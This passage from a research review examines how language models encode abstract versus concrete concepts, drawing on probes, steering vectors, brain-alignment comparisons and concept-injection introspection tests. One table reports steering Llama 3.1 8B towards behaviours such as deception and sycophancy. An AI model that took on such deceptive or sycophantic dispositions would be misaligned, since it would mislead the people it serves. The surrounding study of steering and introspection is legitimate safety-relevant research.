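Correlations with human ratings were already high in the earliest layers. For nouns in sentences, they peaked early and then declined, probably because the ratings describe words in isolation, while later layers take in more of the sentence. To test this, Ghosh and Jiang used 500 pairs of sentences that GPT-5.1 wrote and two people checked. Each pair used the same concrete noun literally and figuratively, such as "chain" in a rusty chain on a gate and a chain of events. From about layer 2 onwards, the predicted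 concreteness was above the noun's human rating in literal sentences and below it in figurative ones. The difference was smaller for verbs, such as "grasp" in grasping a ball and grasping an opportunity.

These results don't settle where a model encodes concreteness in ordinary reading, because the prompt itself asked about concreteness. The correlation also fell to about 0.80 when the noun came earlier in the prompt. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, trained linear probes for 58 word properties in ten models without asking the models to rate anything. Word frequency was easiest to read in early layers, and concreteness and emotional content in later ones. But when the words appeared in context, most properties stayed at 80 to 90 per cent of their peak readability through much of the network. Concreteness can therefore be readable in early layers and still become easier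 to read in later ones.

### A single direction for concreteness

Ghosh and Jiang next looked for a concreteness direction. In each layer, they calculated the difference between the mean activations for sentences with nouns rated at least 4 and sentences with nouns rated at most 2. They stacked these vectors and used singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors, to get one direction for the whole model. Projecting an activation onto that direction gives a single score.

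From the middle layers onwards, this score separated the literal and figurative sentences with an AUROC of about 0.90. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen literal sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen figurative one, so guessing would give 0.50. The direction also worked on existing collections of figurative language without further training. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, multiplied by 100, were:

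| Type of language | Dataset | Concreteness direction | Classifier trained on all 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idiom | MAGPIE | 95.2 | 98.5 |
| Idiom | EPIE | 95.3 | 99.2 |
| Metaphor | VUA | 95.7 | 97.6 |
| Metaphor | MUNCH | 93.2 | 95.1 |
| Metonymy | ConMeC | 60.2 | 62.6 |
| Metonymy | MetFuse | 85.7 | 96.3 |

Metonymy refers to something by naming something related, as when "the church" means its members. The intended meaning is still fairly concrete, so a concreteness direction should perform worse on metonymy, and it did. This suggests that the direction doesn't just track figurative language in general, although the trained classifier did almost as badly on ConMeC.

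Ghosh and Jiang conclude that later layers compress concreteness into one direction, because AUROC fell when they used two, three or four directions instead. However, they averaged the scores from all the directions, which gives an irrelevant direction as much weight as a useful one. Suppose a literal sentence scores 6 on the main direction and a figurative one scores 2, while an unrelated direction gives them −5 and 3. The averages are 0.5 and 2.5, so the figurative sentence now scores higher, even though the main direction still separates the two correctly. The drop in AUROC therefore doesn't show that the other directions contain nothing about concreteness. A safer conclusion is that one direction is enough to recover much of the difference between literal and figurative uses.

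### Steering towards literal or figurative language

Ghosh and Jiang also steered models along the concreteness direction. They asked each model to rewrite sentences "clearly and naturally" while adding the direction at one middle or late layer, with a strength of 40 to steer towards concrete or −40 to steer towards abstract. Two people judged whether each rewrite was literal or figurative. The table shows how many of 100 sentences changed in the intended direction.

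| Model | Figurative to literal, unsteered | Figurative to literal, steered | Literal to figurative, unsteered | Literal to figurative, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39 | 75 | 0 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 | 71 | 0 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45 | 68 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemma2-9B | 52 | 67 | 0 | 9 |

Some changes were small. One sentence described a factory that was shut down in 1972. In Llama's unsteered rewrite, the factory closed, and in its steered rewrite, the factory closed its door.

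The direction seems to influence the output, since no unsteered rewrite of a literal sentence was figurative. But at least 85 of every 100 literal sentences stayed literal under steering. Steered models made 15 to 36 more figurative sentences literal than unsteered models did. Ghosh and Jiang did not compare their direction with a random vector of the same length or measure side effects on other abilities. They also say the direction may include factors correlated with concreteness, and that stronger steering often added noise.

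The weaker results towards the abstract end do not support link 4. Turning a plain sentence into a metaphor requires inventing one, while the models often made figurative sentences literal even without steering. The experiment also changed how concrete the wording was, rather than steering a particular abstract concept such as secrecy.

### Comparing models with brain activity

In *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, Kolling and Toneva (2026) used brain scans of seven people listening to autobiographical stories. They predicted brain activity from two representations of the words in the stories. One was the activations of LLaMA2-7B at layer 15 of 32. The other was SCRIBE, which uses language models to score each word in context on 65 properties, such as taste, motion and social content.

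Squaring the correlation between predicted and measured activity gives the share of variance that a prediction explains. Writing L for LLaMA2-7B and S for SCRIBE, the researchers divided SCRIBE's share into two parts:

shared with the model = r²(L) + r²(S) − r²(L and S together)

unique to SCRIBE = r²(L and S together) − r²(L)

Across the whole brain, r² was 0.039 for the model, 0.028 for SCRIBE and 0.039 for both together. The model and SCRIBE therefore shared about 0.028, nearly everything SCRIBE could predict.

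Kolling and Toneva then repeated the analysis separately for the ten most concrete properties, including "face", "music" and "taste", and the ten most abstract, including "cognition", "benefit" and "fearful". The concrete properties had a larger shared part in the whole brain and in three of four language regions. In the fourth, the lateral temporal cortex, the difference was not significant.

The shared part was probably larger for the concrete properties mainly because they predicted brain activity better in the first place, not because the model represents abstract meaning less well. The shared and unique parts add up to r²(S), the variance that the properties explain by themselves, and the unique part did not differ reliably between the two sets. If the model lacked abstract information that the brain uses, the abstract properties should have had a larger unique part. Kolling and Toneva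 expected this and did not find it, but the unique part was very small, and a difference could easily go undetected in a study of seven people.

Their comparison also concerned abstract properties of words rather than abstract words. A word such as "grandmother" gets a score for both "face" and "benefit". *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite pattern in a similar kind of comparison. It compared four models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. The models agreed with people most on properties not tied to particular senses or movements (such as emotional arousal), less on sensory properties and least on movement. Whether models seem more human-like on concrete or abstract aspects of meaning therefore depends on the measure.

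### Whether models process abstract words differently

The nearest thing to a direct test of link 2 comes from Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026), in *Grounded Concreteness*. As a transformer processes a token, it draws information from that token and earlier ones in proportions called attention weights. If abstract words need more context, their attention should be spread over more tokens. Roy and colleagues measured the spread with entropy:

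H = −Σ a log a

where each a is one attention weight. Four equal weights of 0.25 have an entropy of 1.39, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of only 0.17.

Concreteness was only weakly correlated with lower entropy. The correlation, averaged across layers, was −0.12 in the text-only Llama 3.1 8B and −0.02 in the 70B version. Concreteness accounts for about 1.4 per cent of the variation in entropy in the smaller model and almost none in the larger one. The correlations were somewhat stronger in related models trained on images as well as text, at −0.16 and −0.10.

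Even this small effect may have other causes. Roy and colleagues did not control for word frequency. They also gave articles and prepositions missing from the human norms a concreteness score of 0, and missing names a score of 5, so some of the correlation could reflect grammar. Later tokens also have more text before them, which can raise their entropy regardless of their meaning.

Weaker evidence comes from an independent researcher's informal experiment on Gemma 3 270M, a very small model. The experiment used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researcher compared the features active for ten abstract topics, such as censorship and immigration policy, with those active for ten concrete ones, such as limestone and blood. The researcher calculated overlap by dividing the number of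 features active for both groups by the number active for either.

The overlap was only 0.059 with the original prompts, but those prompts asked about "the debate over" abstract topics and "the components of" concrete ones, so the researcher tried other wordings. The overlap averaged 0.169 across five prompt templates and was 0.154 for the words alone. It rose to 0.325 in about 280 Wikipedia sentences, so the separation was weaker in natural text but did not disappear.

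Fifty-seven features favoured concrete words in at least four of the five templates, while only 18 consistently favoured abstract words. We would expect this if the representation of abstract words depended more on context. But about 30 per cent of these features seemed to track accidents of the word list, such as the letter "m", and the abstract topics were mostly political. All the features were also active in the Wikipedia sentences, though the researcher did not check whether they still favoured the same group of words. The researcher also did not delete any features to see what they do, or compare them with features used in reasoning.

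Link 2 is still mostly untested. The small effects are in the predicted direction, but none of these experiments matched abstract and concrete words for frequency and number of senses before measuring how much context changes their representations.

### Representing a concept and using it

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether models rely on the abstract representations they contain. They used seven relations between words, such as opposites, synonyms and plurals. In this paper, a representation is also called abstract if it stays the same when the format of the question changes, so a relation such as singular to plural can be abstract even when every word in the examples is concrete.

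The models learned each relation from examples in the prompt, such as "hot" followed by "cold". The prompts used open questions in English, open questions in another language, and English multiple-choice questions. The researchers then used two methods to rank the models' attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens.

To find the attention heads that drive performance, researchers scrambled the examples so that the prompt no longer showed a consistent relation. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Adding up the outputs of the most effective heads gives a function vector. To find the heads that represent the relation itself, the researchers looked for heads whose outputs were similar for prompts that shared a relation, even if their formats differed. Adding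 up the outputs of these heads gives a concept vector.

The two kinds of attention head were in similar layers, with little overlap between them. In all four models, the two top-five lists had no heads in common, and the two top-20 lists shared between zero and four. A function vector taken from open questions was nearly at right angles to the vector for the same relation taken from multiple-choice questions.

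In a steering experiment, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt containing examples of opposites and of translation into French, followed by the word "salty". Without steering, the model gave the French translation a higher probability than "sweet", which had only 2 per cent. The table shows which token's probability rose most when the researchers added a vector for opposites, and by how many percentage points.

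| Prompts used to build the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su", the start of a French word for "sweet", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice in English | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

Function vectors generally had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors were more consistent across formats. But concept vectors had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads may detect a relation that other heads then apply, or may be part of a backup circuit. They chose heads that represented all seven relations at once, so they could have missed heads specialised for a single relation.

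For link 3, this is a reason not to assume that a model uses its abstract representations to solve problems. In these simple tasks, the heads with the most abstract representations were mostly not the ones that produced the answers. The result also suggests that vectors built from multiple-choice questions, like those of Panickssery and colleagues, may encode the question format as well as the intended behaviour.

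## Tests that inject abstract and concrete nouns into a model

Concept injection tests many nouns the same way, by adding each word's vector to a model's activations and asking whether the model detects it. In one study, Claude Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", while in another, Gemma3-27B never reported detecting "irony", "karma" or "skepticism". The choice of words and the scoring probably explain part of the difference. Neither result shows how well abstract concepts can be steered, because whether a model reports a vector doesn't determine whether the vector steers its output.

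### How the test works

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, developed the test on Anthropic's Claude models. To build a vector for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the residual stream at the last token before the reply, and subtracted the average recording for 100 other nouns:

v = h(bread) − mean h(baseline nouns)

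Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs, but here the positive side is a single prompt.

The model then reads a short conversation in which a researcher explains that they can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half the trials. The model's scripted answer is "Ok". The researcher then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues while the model writes its reply.

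A second language model grades the reply, counting it as a success only if it is coherent, affirms that there is an injected thought, and then names the right concept or something close to it. The affirmation must come first because a model that has already written the word could infer the injection by reading its own text. In one failed trial, Opus 4.1 denied any injection, wrote the word "amphitheaters" where it made no sense, and only then said it had detected a thought about amphitheaters. At the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials. It never claimed an injection in 100 trials without one.

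Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, ran the test on open-weight models and scored detection and identification separately. Their detection rate is the share of injected trials on which the model coherently reports a thought, whether or not it names the right one. To measure identification alone, they wrote the start of the model's reply so that it already reported an injected thought, and the model only had to say what the thought was about. In all these studies, "detecting" and "noticing" describe what the model writes and are not claims about experience.

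### Opposite results in Claude and Gemma

Lindsey compared five categories of 50 vectors each: famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs. Macar and colleagues tested 500 concepts, with 100 trials for each.

| | Lindsey | Macar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemma3-27B |
| Layer | About two-thirds of the way through | 37 of 62 |
| Steering strength | 2 | 4 |
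| What counts as success | Noticing the thought, then naming it | Noticing the thought |
| Best results | Abstract nouns, such as justice and betrayal | Mostly concrete, sensory words, such as garlic and scorpions |
| Worst results | No category scored zero | Irony, karma, skepticism, silk, pillows and mirrors, all at zero |

Gemma's average detection rate was 38.2 per cent. It detected 55 words at least 90 per cent of the time, including garlic (100 per cent), chocolate (99) and trees (97), and never detected 63 others. Concreteness can't fully explain the difference, because silk and pillows went undetected even though people can see and touch them as easily as garlic. Macar and colleagues describe the undetected concrete words as generic and the well-detected ones as distinctive, but they based this on inspecting the ranking and did not use human concreteness ratings.

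Distinctiveness could also account for much of the result in Claude. Lindsey's 50 concrete nouns are nearly all ordinary manufactured things, such as hats, desks, pencils and ceilings, with no foods, animals or weather. They are more like pillows than scorpions, and "mirrors" is on the list. The abstract nouns include dramatic ones such as evil, chaos, betrayal and victory, and Lindsey remarks that Opus 4.1 seemed best at noticing abstract concepts with some emotional charge. The test may therefore have compared striking abstract words with dull concrete ones. Distinctiveness can't explain everything, because "trees", which Gemma nearly always detected, is also on Lindsey's concrete list.

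The scoring could also matter, because Opus 4.1 had to name the concept, while the ranking of Gemma's words measures only whether the model noticed the injection. Abstract nouns may be easier to name acceptably because they have more near-synonyms. When Lindsey injected "secrecy", for example, the model wrote of "concealment, hiddenness, or privacy", but "ceilings" has fewer good substitutes. Opus 4.1 could therefore score higher on abstract nouns even if it noticed them less often than concrete ones.

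### The reply about irony

One of Gemma's replies looks like direct support for the hypothesis. With the vector for "irony" injected, Gemma replied that it detected no injected thought and that everything seemed normal, then called the question tricky and said it felt "a bit like a character in a philosophical joke". The concept seems to have shaped the reply even though Gemma reported no injected thought. Macar and colleagues suggest that nothing seemed out of place because the concept passed as a natural continuation of the model's reasoning. This is roughly what we would expect if abstract concepts share machinery with general reasoning, as link 3 of the hypothesis proposes.

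But it is a single reply, chosen as an illustration. A model asked to search its own mind for planted thoughts might well joke about it without any injection. To show that the vector caused the joke, researchers would need to count similar remarks in trials with no injection.

Concrete nouns, like abstract ones, can influence a model's reply even when the model denies detecting them. When Lindsey injected "ocean", Opus 4.1 denied detecting a thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Gemma, injected with "mirrors", denied any injection but wrote about the limits of self-perception.

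A concept like irony may also be harder to detect because it fits the conversation. Macar and colleagues subtracted the average vector of the poorly detected words from that of the well-detected words, and measured where ordinary prompts fall along the resulting direction. Prompts about concrete objects, coding and science averaged about +2,300 to +2,700, towards the well-detected end. Prompts about abstract concepts, self-correction and the model's own identity averaged about −2,500 to −3,500, towards the poorly detected end. The test asks the model about its own internals, so an abstract vector may push the activations roughly where that question already puts them, while "garlic" pushes them somewhere that makes no sense in context.

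Researchers could compare these two explanations by running the same test in the middle of a conversation about cooking. If noticing a word depends on how well it matches the conversation, garlic should become harder to notice and irony easier. If irony blends into reasoning of every kind, it should stay hard to notice.

### How Gemma arrives at "yes" or "no"

Macar and colleagues also traced how Gemma decides whether to report a thought. They used transcoders, which break part of a layer's computation down into features, much as a sparse autoencoder does with activations. The mechanism they found has two stages:

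1. Features in the layers soon after the injection become more active as the vector gets stronger. Macar and colleagues call them evidence carriers. There are hundreds of thousands, and each contributes very little. Some relate to the injected topic, such as features for geological terms when the word is "granite", and others respond to interjections and changes of subject.
2. The evidence carriers suppress a much smaller group of features in later layers, called gates, which push the model towards answering "No". The most important gate, in layer 45, normally responds to text that leads up to an emphatic "no". When the gates are quiet enough, the model can answer "Yes".

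To test this, the researchers injected concepts but reset up to 200 gates to the activity they have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they copied the gates' activity from injected trials into trials without an injection, the model reported a thought up to 25.1 per cent of the time. Resetting the gates reduced identification much less, from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent, so naming a concept must rely largely on other parts of the model.

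For poorly detected words, the gates stay more active, so Gemma keeps its default answer of "No". This explains how Gemma misses a word, but the explanation is the same for an abstract word as for the concrete word "monuments", which Gemma also never detected. Macar and colleagues did not test whether the evidence carriers or gates also take part in arithmetic, logic or other reasoning tasks, so their work does not test link 3.

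### Vector size, the baseline and training

Subtracting an average of common nouns may treat abstract and concrete words unequally. By a rough count, only about a dozen of Lindsey's 100 baseline nouns are abstract, including "justice", "patience" and "knowledge". Suppose one number in the residual stream is 3 for every concrete noun and −3 for every abstract one. With 88 concrete and 12 abstract nouns, the baseline average is

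0.88 × 3 + 0.12 × (−3) = 2.28

The vector for "desks" then has 3 − 2.28 = 0.72 in that position, and the vector for "justice" has −3 − 2.28 = −5.28. At a strength of 2, injecting "desks" shifts the number by 1.44 and injecting "justice" shifts it by −10.56. The vector for "justice" therefore pushes strongly towards abstractness in general, in addition to whatever is specific to justice. It may also be longer, which would make it easier to notice.

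This could help explain why Opus 4.1 did well on abstract nouns. But it can't explain why the two studies differ, because Macar and colleagues subtracted a similar average and many of their abstract words still did badly.

They also ruled out vector length as the main cause in Gemma. Longer vectors were detected slightly less often (a correlation of −0.15), but the correlation became +0.16 after they controlled for each word's position along the direction that separates well-detected from poorly detected words. Vectors near the poorly detected end tended to be longer (a correlation of −0.37), as we would expect for abstract words from the arithmetic above.

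A word's position along that direction accounts for about 31 per cent of the variation in detection between words. The direction captures more than concreteness. Its positive end is associated with words such as "facts" and "knowledge" and its negative end with "confused" and "ambiguous". Adding it to unrelated prompts also made Gemma's replies more assertive and less cautious. The direction may encode something closer to factual confidence, which happens to be associated with concrete nouns.

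The rest of each vector matters about as much as its position along this direction. When Macar and colleagues gave well-detected words the position of a poorly detected word, detection fell from 66.1 to 39.0 per cent. When they kept the position but replaced the rest of the vector, detection fell to 44.4 per cent.

Another influential direction runs from animals, such as eagles and beetles, to abstract ideas, such as frustration and probability. Gemma could detect steering towards either end, so steering towards abstract ideas can be detectable even in this model.

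Differences in training could also produce different results. The base version of Gemma, which was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant, reported an injection in 42.3 per cent of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. To find when this changes, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have published versions from each stage of training. The model first distinguished the two kinds of trial after direct preference optimisation, which trains it on pairs of better and worse replies.

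Learning to refuse requests also affects a model's answers. Deleting the direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent at a strength of 2, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. Anthropic and Google train their models differently, so the results for abstract nouns may partly reflect what each model has learned to say about its inner states. To find out, researchers would need to test the same words on both companies' models and score the answers in the same way.

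### Detection without identification in 821 words

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested two larger open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, on Lindsey's original 50 words plus 771 common nouns chosen to vary in frequency and concreteness. The models often reported a thought without naming the right one. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected 3.6 to 53.9 per cent of injections but correctly identified 1.3 to 13.9 per cent. Llama detected 4.3 to 31.7 per cent and correctly identified 0.7 to 12.9 per cent.

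When the models named the wrong concept, the most common answer was "apple", which made up 74.8 per cent of these errors for Qwen and 21.3 per cent for Llama. "Apple" seems to be Qwen's default example of a word, since the model gives it a probability of 97 per cent when asked to name a word. Llama doesn't have this default, so the reason for its "apple" answers is less clear.

Even excluding guesses of "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete than the words Lederman and Mahowald injected, averaging 4.06 against 3.70 on the five-point scale of human ratings. Llama's were more concrete by 0.28 points. They were also more common and more pleasant. This shows which words the models produce when they fail to identify the injected one, but does not show that they detect concrete words more often.

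However, the preference for concrete guesses could distort comparisons of how well models identify abstract and concrete nouns. Lederman and Mahowald told their grader to be very lenient and accept any closely related word. A model that always guessed "apple" would probably get credit for "fruit", "banana" and "lemon", which are all in the set, but never for "loyalty".

Lederman and Mahowald do not report how detection varies with concreteness. The nearest evidence is in an appendix, where they list the ten words that each model detected most often, in order to reuse them in another experiment:

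| Model | Most detected words |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | effect, statement, program, winner, editor, situation, sample, title, reaction, artist |
| Llama 3.1 405B | personality, forest, genius, privilege, balance, coincidence, quarters, species, success, competition |

Most of Llama's words are abstract. Four of them ("privilege", "balance", "success" and "competition") are also among Lindsey's 50 abstract nouns, although only about 20 of the 821 words are on that list. Qwen's list mixes abstract words with words for people. Neither model's list resembles garlic, thunderstorms and scorpions, and if anything, these models are closer to Opus 4.1 than to Gemma.

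This is weak evidence, because twenty words from the top of two rankings may not be representative of the other 801. Each word also had only 75 trials in Qwen and 32 in Llama, spread across many layers and strengths. Some of the detections may not be genuine. At many layers, the steered models were about as likely to report an injected thought in a different model, described in a transcript, as in themselves. Lederman and Mahowald also asked Qwen whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Even at one of the layers where Qwen's reports about itself seemed more trustworthy, 16.3 per cent of its coherent replies were yes.

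A general tendency to say "yes" can produce the whole effect in a small model. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected vectors into Llama 3.1 8B and measured how far the model moved towards "YES". The shift was almost the same whether they asked about an injected thought or asked an absurd question, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Lindsey ran a similar check on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions.

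Hahami and colleagues avoided the problem by showing the model ten sentences, injecting a vector into one of them, and asking which it was. Accuracy reached 88 per cent, against 10 per cent for guessing, but only when they injected the vector in an early layer. Vectors for "origami", "illusions" and "recursion" each reached 100 per cent at some setting, so both abstract and concrete concepts can be easy to locate. The results can't show which kind is easier, because the researchers built most of the abstract vectors from contrasting sentences and the others from single nouns.

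A model might also find the right sentence through the meaning of the injected vector. In one researcher's informal experiment, Qwen 2.5 14B had to choose among five sentences, one of which had a vector injected into it. It picked that sentence 89.2 per cent of the time when asked about an injection, 90.0 per cent when asked which sentence was the most abstract, and 1.0 per cent when asked which was the most concrete. The vectors came from pairs such as "dog" and "animal", so they probably made the sentence seem more general. The model could then have answered correctly without detecting the injection.

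### Noticing a vector and being steered by it

A steering experiment asks whether the vector changes the model's behaviour in the intended way. Concept injection asks whether the model reports that something has happened to it. The examples above include every combination of the two:

| Injected word | Model | Did it report a thought? | Did the concept appear in the reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garlic | Gemma3-27B | Yes | Yes |
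| Many of the 821 nouns | Qwen3-235B | Yes | No, it guessed "apple" |
| Irony | Gemma3-27B | No | Apparently |
| Ocean | Claude Opus 4.1 | No | Yes |
| Silk | Gemma3-27B | No | No |

The "irony" trial might count as a modest success if the aim were to make Gemma write with more irony. An engineer could want a vector that changes the tone of a reply without prompting the model to remark on it. Even if the model detects a vector at once, the vector may have no useful effect. Opus 4.1 reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials with large random vectors, which had no intended concept.

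Timing experiments also separate detection from identification. Lederman and Mahowald stopped adding the vector just before Qwen began its reply. The model still reported an injected thought at about the same rate, but at middle and later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct guesses also tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones, by up to 30 words. It seems that the model first detects something unusual, and that continued steering then leads it to write about the concept. Identification is therefore more like ordinary steering than detection is, though it still measures only whether a topic comes up.

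Detection may not be specific to injected vectors. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials that pushed the model towards a concept with a prompt instead of changing its activations. Four open-weight models often classified these trials as injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two. A low detection rate for abstract nouns could therefore mean that injecting them leaves the model in a less unusual state, but it would not show which parts of the model they affect.

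Link 4 of the hypothesis concerns failed steering and side effects, and detection rates measure neither. Neither Opus 4.1's success with "justice" nor Gemma's failure with "irony" is therefore good evidence for or against the link. Concept injection would be more informative if researchers also measured how strongly each vector influences the model when the prompt doesn't mention injected thoughts. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) includes a comparison of this kind for models that process images. Its baseline prompt asks only for the main object in the picture, so if the model names the injected concept instead, the vector has steered its answer without the model being asked whether it noticed anything.

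## Whether steering succeeds less often on abstract targets

Link 4 of the hypothesis predicts, among other things, that steering fails more often when the target is abstract. Most of the direct comparisons suggest the opposite. On average, steering has succeeded more often at giving small models a persona or tone than at making them follow a formatting rule, and it has done worst at producing exact wording. But none of these comparisons sorted its targets by concreteness ratings, and how researchers build the vector can affect the result more than which target they choose.

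### Success rates for 150 targets

Fan and colleagues made the largest comparison with a dataset called ASTEER. It has 50 targets at each of three levels: surface form (low), features such as sarcasm (mid), and personas, topics and the framing of a whole reply (high).

For each target, the researchers generated 50 texts that showed it and 50 that did not. From these they built two vectors, a difference of means and the weights of a linear probe. They then steered three small models as the models answered 50 everyday instructions, using 45 strengths for the difference of means and 18 for the probe:

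150 targets × 50 prompts × (45 + 18) strengths × 3 models = 1,417,500 replies

GPT-5-nano labelled each reply as too weakly steered, successful or too strongly steered. On a sample of 600 replies, its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Fan and colleagues left out any prompt that already produced the target without steering, such as a request to summarise a research paper when the target was a formal tone. The table gives the percentage of successful replies.

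| Model | Vector | Low-level | Mid-level | High-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Difference of means | 10.3 | 24.1 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Probe | 6.9 | 13.2 | 12.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Difference of means | 12.2 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Probe | 14.7 | 29.8 | 26.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Difference of means | 9.2 | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Probe | 10.4 | 24.5 | 21.8 |

In every row, steering succeeded about half as often on low-level targets as on mid-level ones, and slightly less often on high-level targets than on mid-level ones. If "abstract" means global style, this is the opposite of what link 4 predicts.

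The result doesn't refute the link between concreteness and steering success, because the three levels don't measure concreteness. By a count of the published list, 13 of the 50 high-level targets are topics, including cooking, music and machine learning, and 19 are personas. The list also classes a reply with "clear sections and subheadings" as high-level but one with markdown headings as low-level. It doesn't include honesty, secrecy or avoiding harm.

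Many low-level targets are also hard for reasons unrelated to concreteness. For example, writing exactly three bullet points, exactly four sentences or rhyming couplets requires counting or planning. A vector that pushes the same way at every token has no obvious way to stop the model after the third bullet point. Fan and colleagues kept some targets that looked impossible because they wanted to predict failures as well as successes.

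The percentages are also averages over all 45 strengths, most of which nobody would use. Suppose steering towards one target succeeds on every prompt at 5 strengths and never at the others, for an average of 11 per cent. Steering towards another succeeds on half the prompts at 20 strengths and never at the others, for an average of 22 per cent. An engineer who can tune the strength would find the first target easier to steer, although its score is half as high. The low-level targets may simply work over a narrower range of strengths. ASTEER also does not measure side effects on other tasks, so it can test only the first half of link 4.

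Fan and colleagues used the dataset to train SteerBoost, which predicts from the first few tokens of a reply whether steering will succeed. It compares the activations for those tokens with and without the vector, then uses a set of decision trees to predict one of the three labels. Its accuracy was measured by macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that counts the three labels equally. With difference-of-means vectors, it scored about 0.8 on targets it had trained on and about 0.7 on 30 new ones. The first two tokens supplied more than three-quarters of the useful information, and the direction the activations moved was more informative than the distance.

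SteerBoost can therefore save much of the computation that tuning requires. When Fan and colleagues tried up to 20 strengths in the order it recommended, they found about 98 per cent of the successes that a search of all 45 would find, while generating about 11 per cent as much text. SteerBoost succeeds on new targets even though none of its inputs describes how abstract a target is. This suggests that much of the outcome depends on how a vector moves the activations, whatever the concept, though abstract concepts could still tend to produce vectors that move them in ways less likely to succeed.

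### From a general aim to exact wording

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, avoided two of these problems by testing the same aim at three levels of detail and tuning the steering strength on separate examples. When the aim was enthusiasm, for example, the reply only had to be enthusiastic at the broadest level, had to use celebratory emphasis at the middle level, and had to contain the word "hooray" at the narrowest. The 72 targets covered sentiment, personality and features of language.

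A language model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 4, for expressing the target, following the instruction and fluency. The table shows the harmonic mean of the three scores, averaged here over the three subject areas. The prompts described the target without giving examples.

| Model | Method | General aim | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
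| Gemma-2-9B | Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Difference of means | 2.69 | 2.70 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Prompt | 2.75 | 2.84 | 3.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Difference of means | 2.68 | 2.83 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompt | 2.85 | 3.12 | 2.72 |

Steering did about as well as prompting when the aim was general and failed almost completely when the aim was an exact word or phrase. Part of the difference existed before steering, since unsteered Gemma scored about 1.2 on general aims and only 0.07 on exact wording. But steering also added 1.8 points to the score for general aims and almost nothing to the score for exact wording.

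Xu and colleagues call exact wording the least abstract level, so this result also goes against link 4. But it may reflect the kind of vector more than abstractness. A constant vector pushes on every token, while "hooray" has to appear in one place. RePS, a method that trains the vector on pairs of better and worse replies, scored 1.92 on exact wording in Gemma and about 1.0 in the other two models.

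Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested targets closer to those that matter for safety. They built difference-of-means vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and used GPT-4.1 to score how strongly each reply showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
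| Misalignment, such as deception and sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has but can't easily supply knowledge, such as the details of Marie Curie's life. Deception and extraversion are abstract in most senses, and steering did at least as well as prompting on both groups.

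The scores need some caution because they measure how often the behaviour appears, not the quality of the reply. Average relevance to the question was 44.0 with steering and about 80 with prompting, so many of these successes would count as too strongly steered in ASTEER. Hallucination gained most over prompting, by more than 60 points, but a model giving irrelevant replies may invent things anyway. The order of the groups also differed between analyses. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, personas and style cues peaked highest, and personality traits and misalignment peaked lower. Public figures did worst in both analyses.

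### Topics under expert routing

Comparing topics comes closer to comparing concrete and abstract words. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma tested nine topics in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. At each layer, the model's router scores 128 experts, or specialised sub-networks, and sends the token through the top eight. For each topic, the researchers found the expert that the router most often selected at each layer for words about that topic. They then raised that expert's score in 16 middle layers so that the router would select it.

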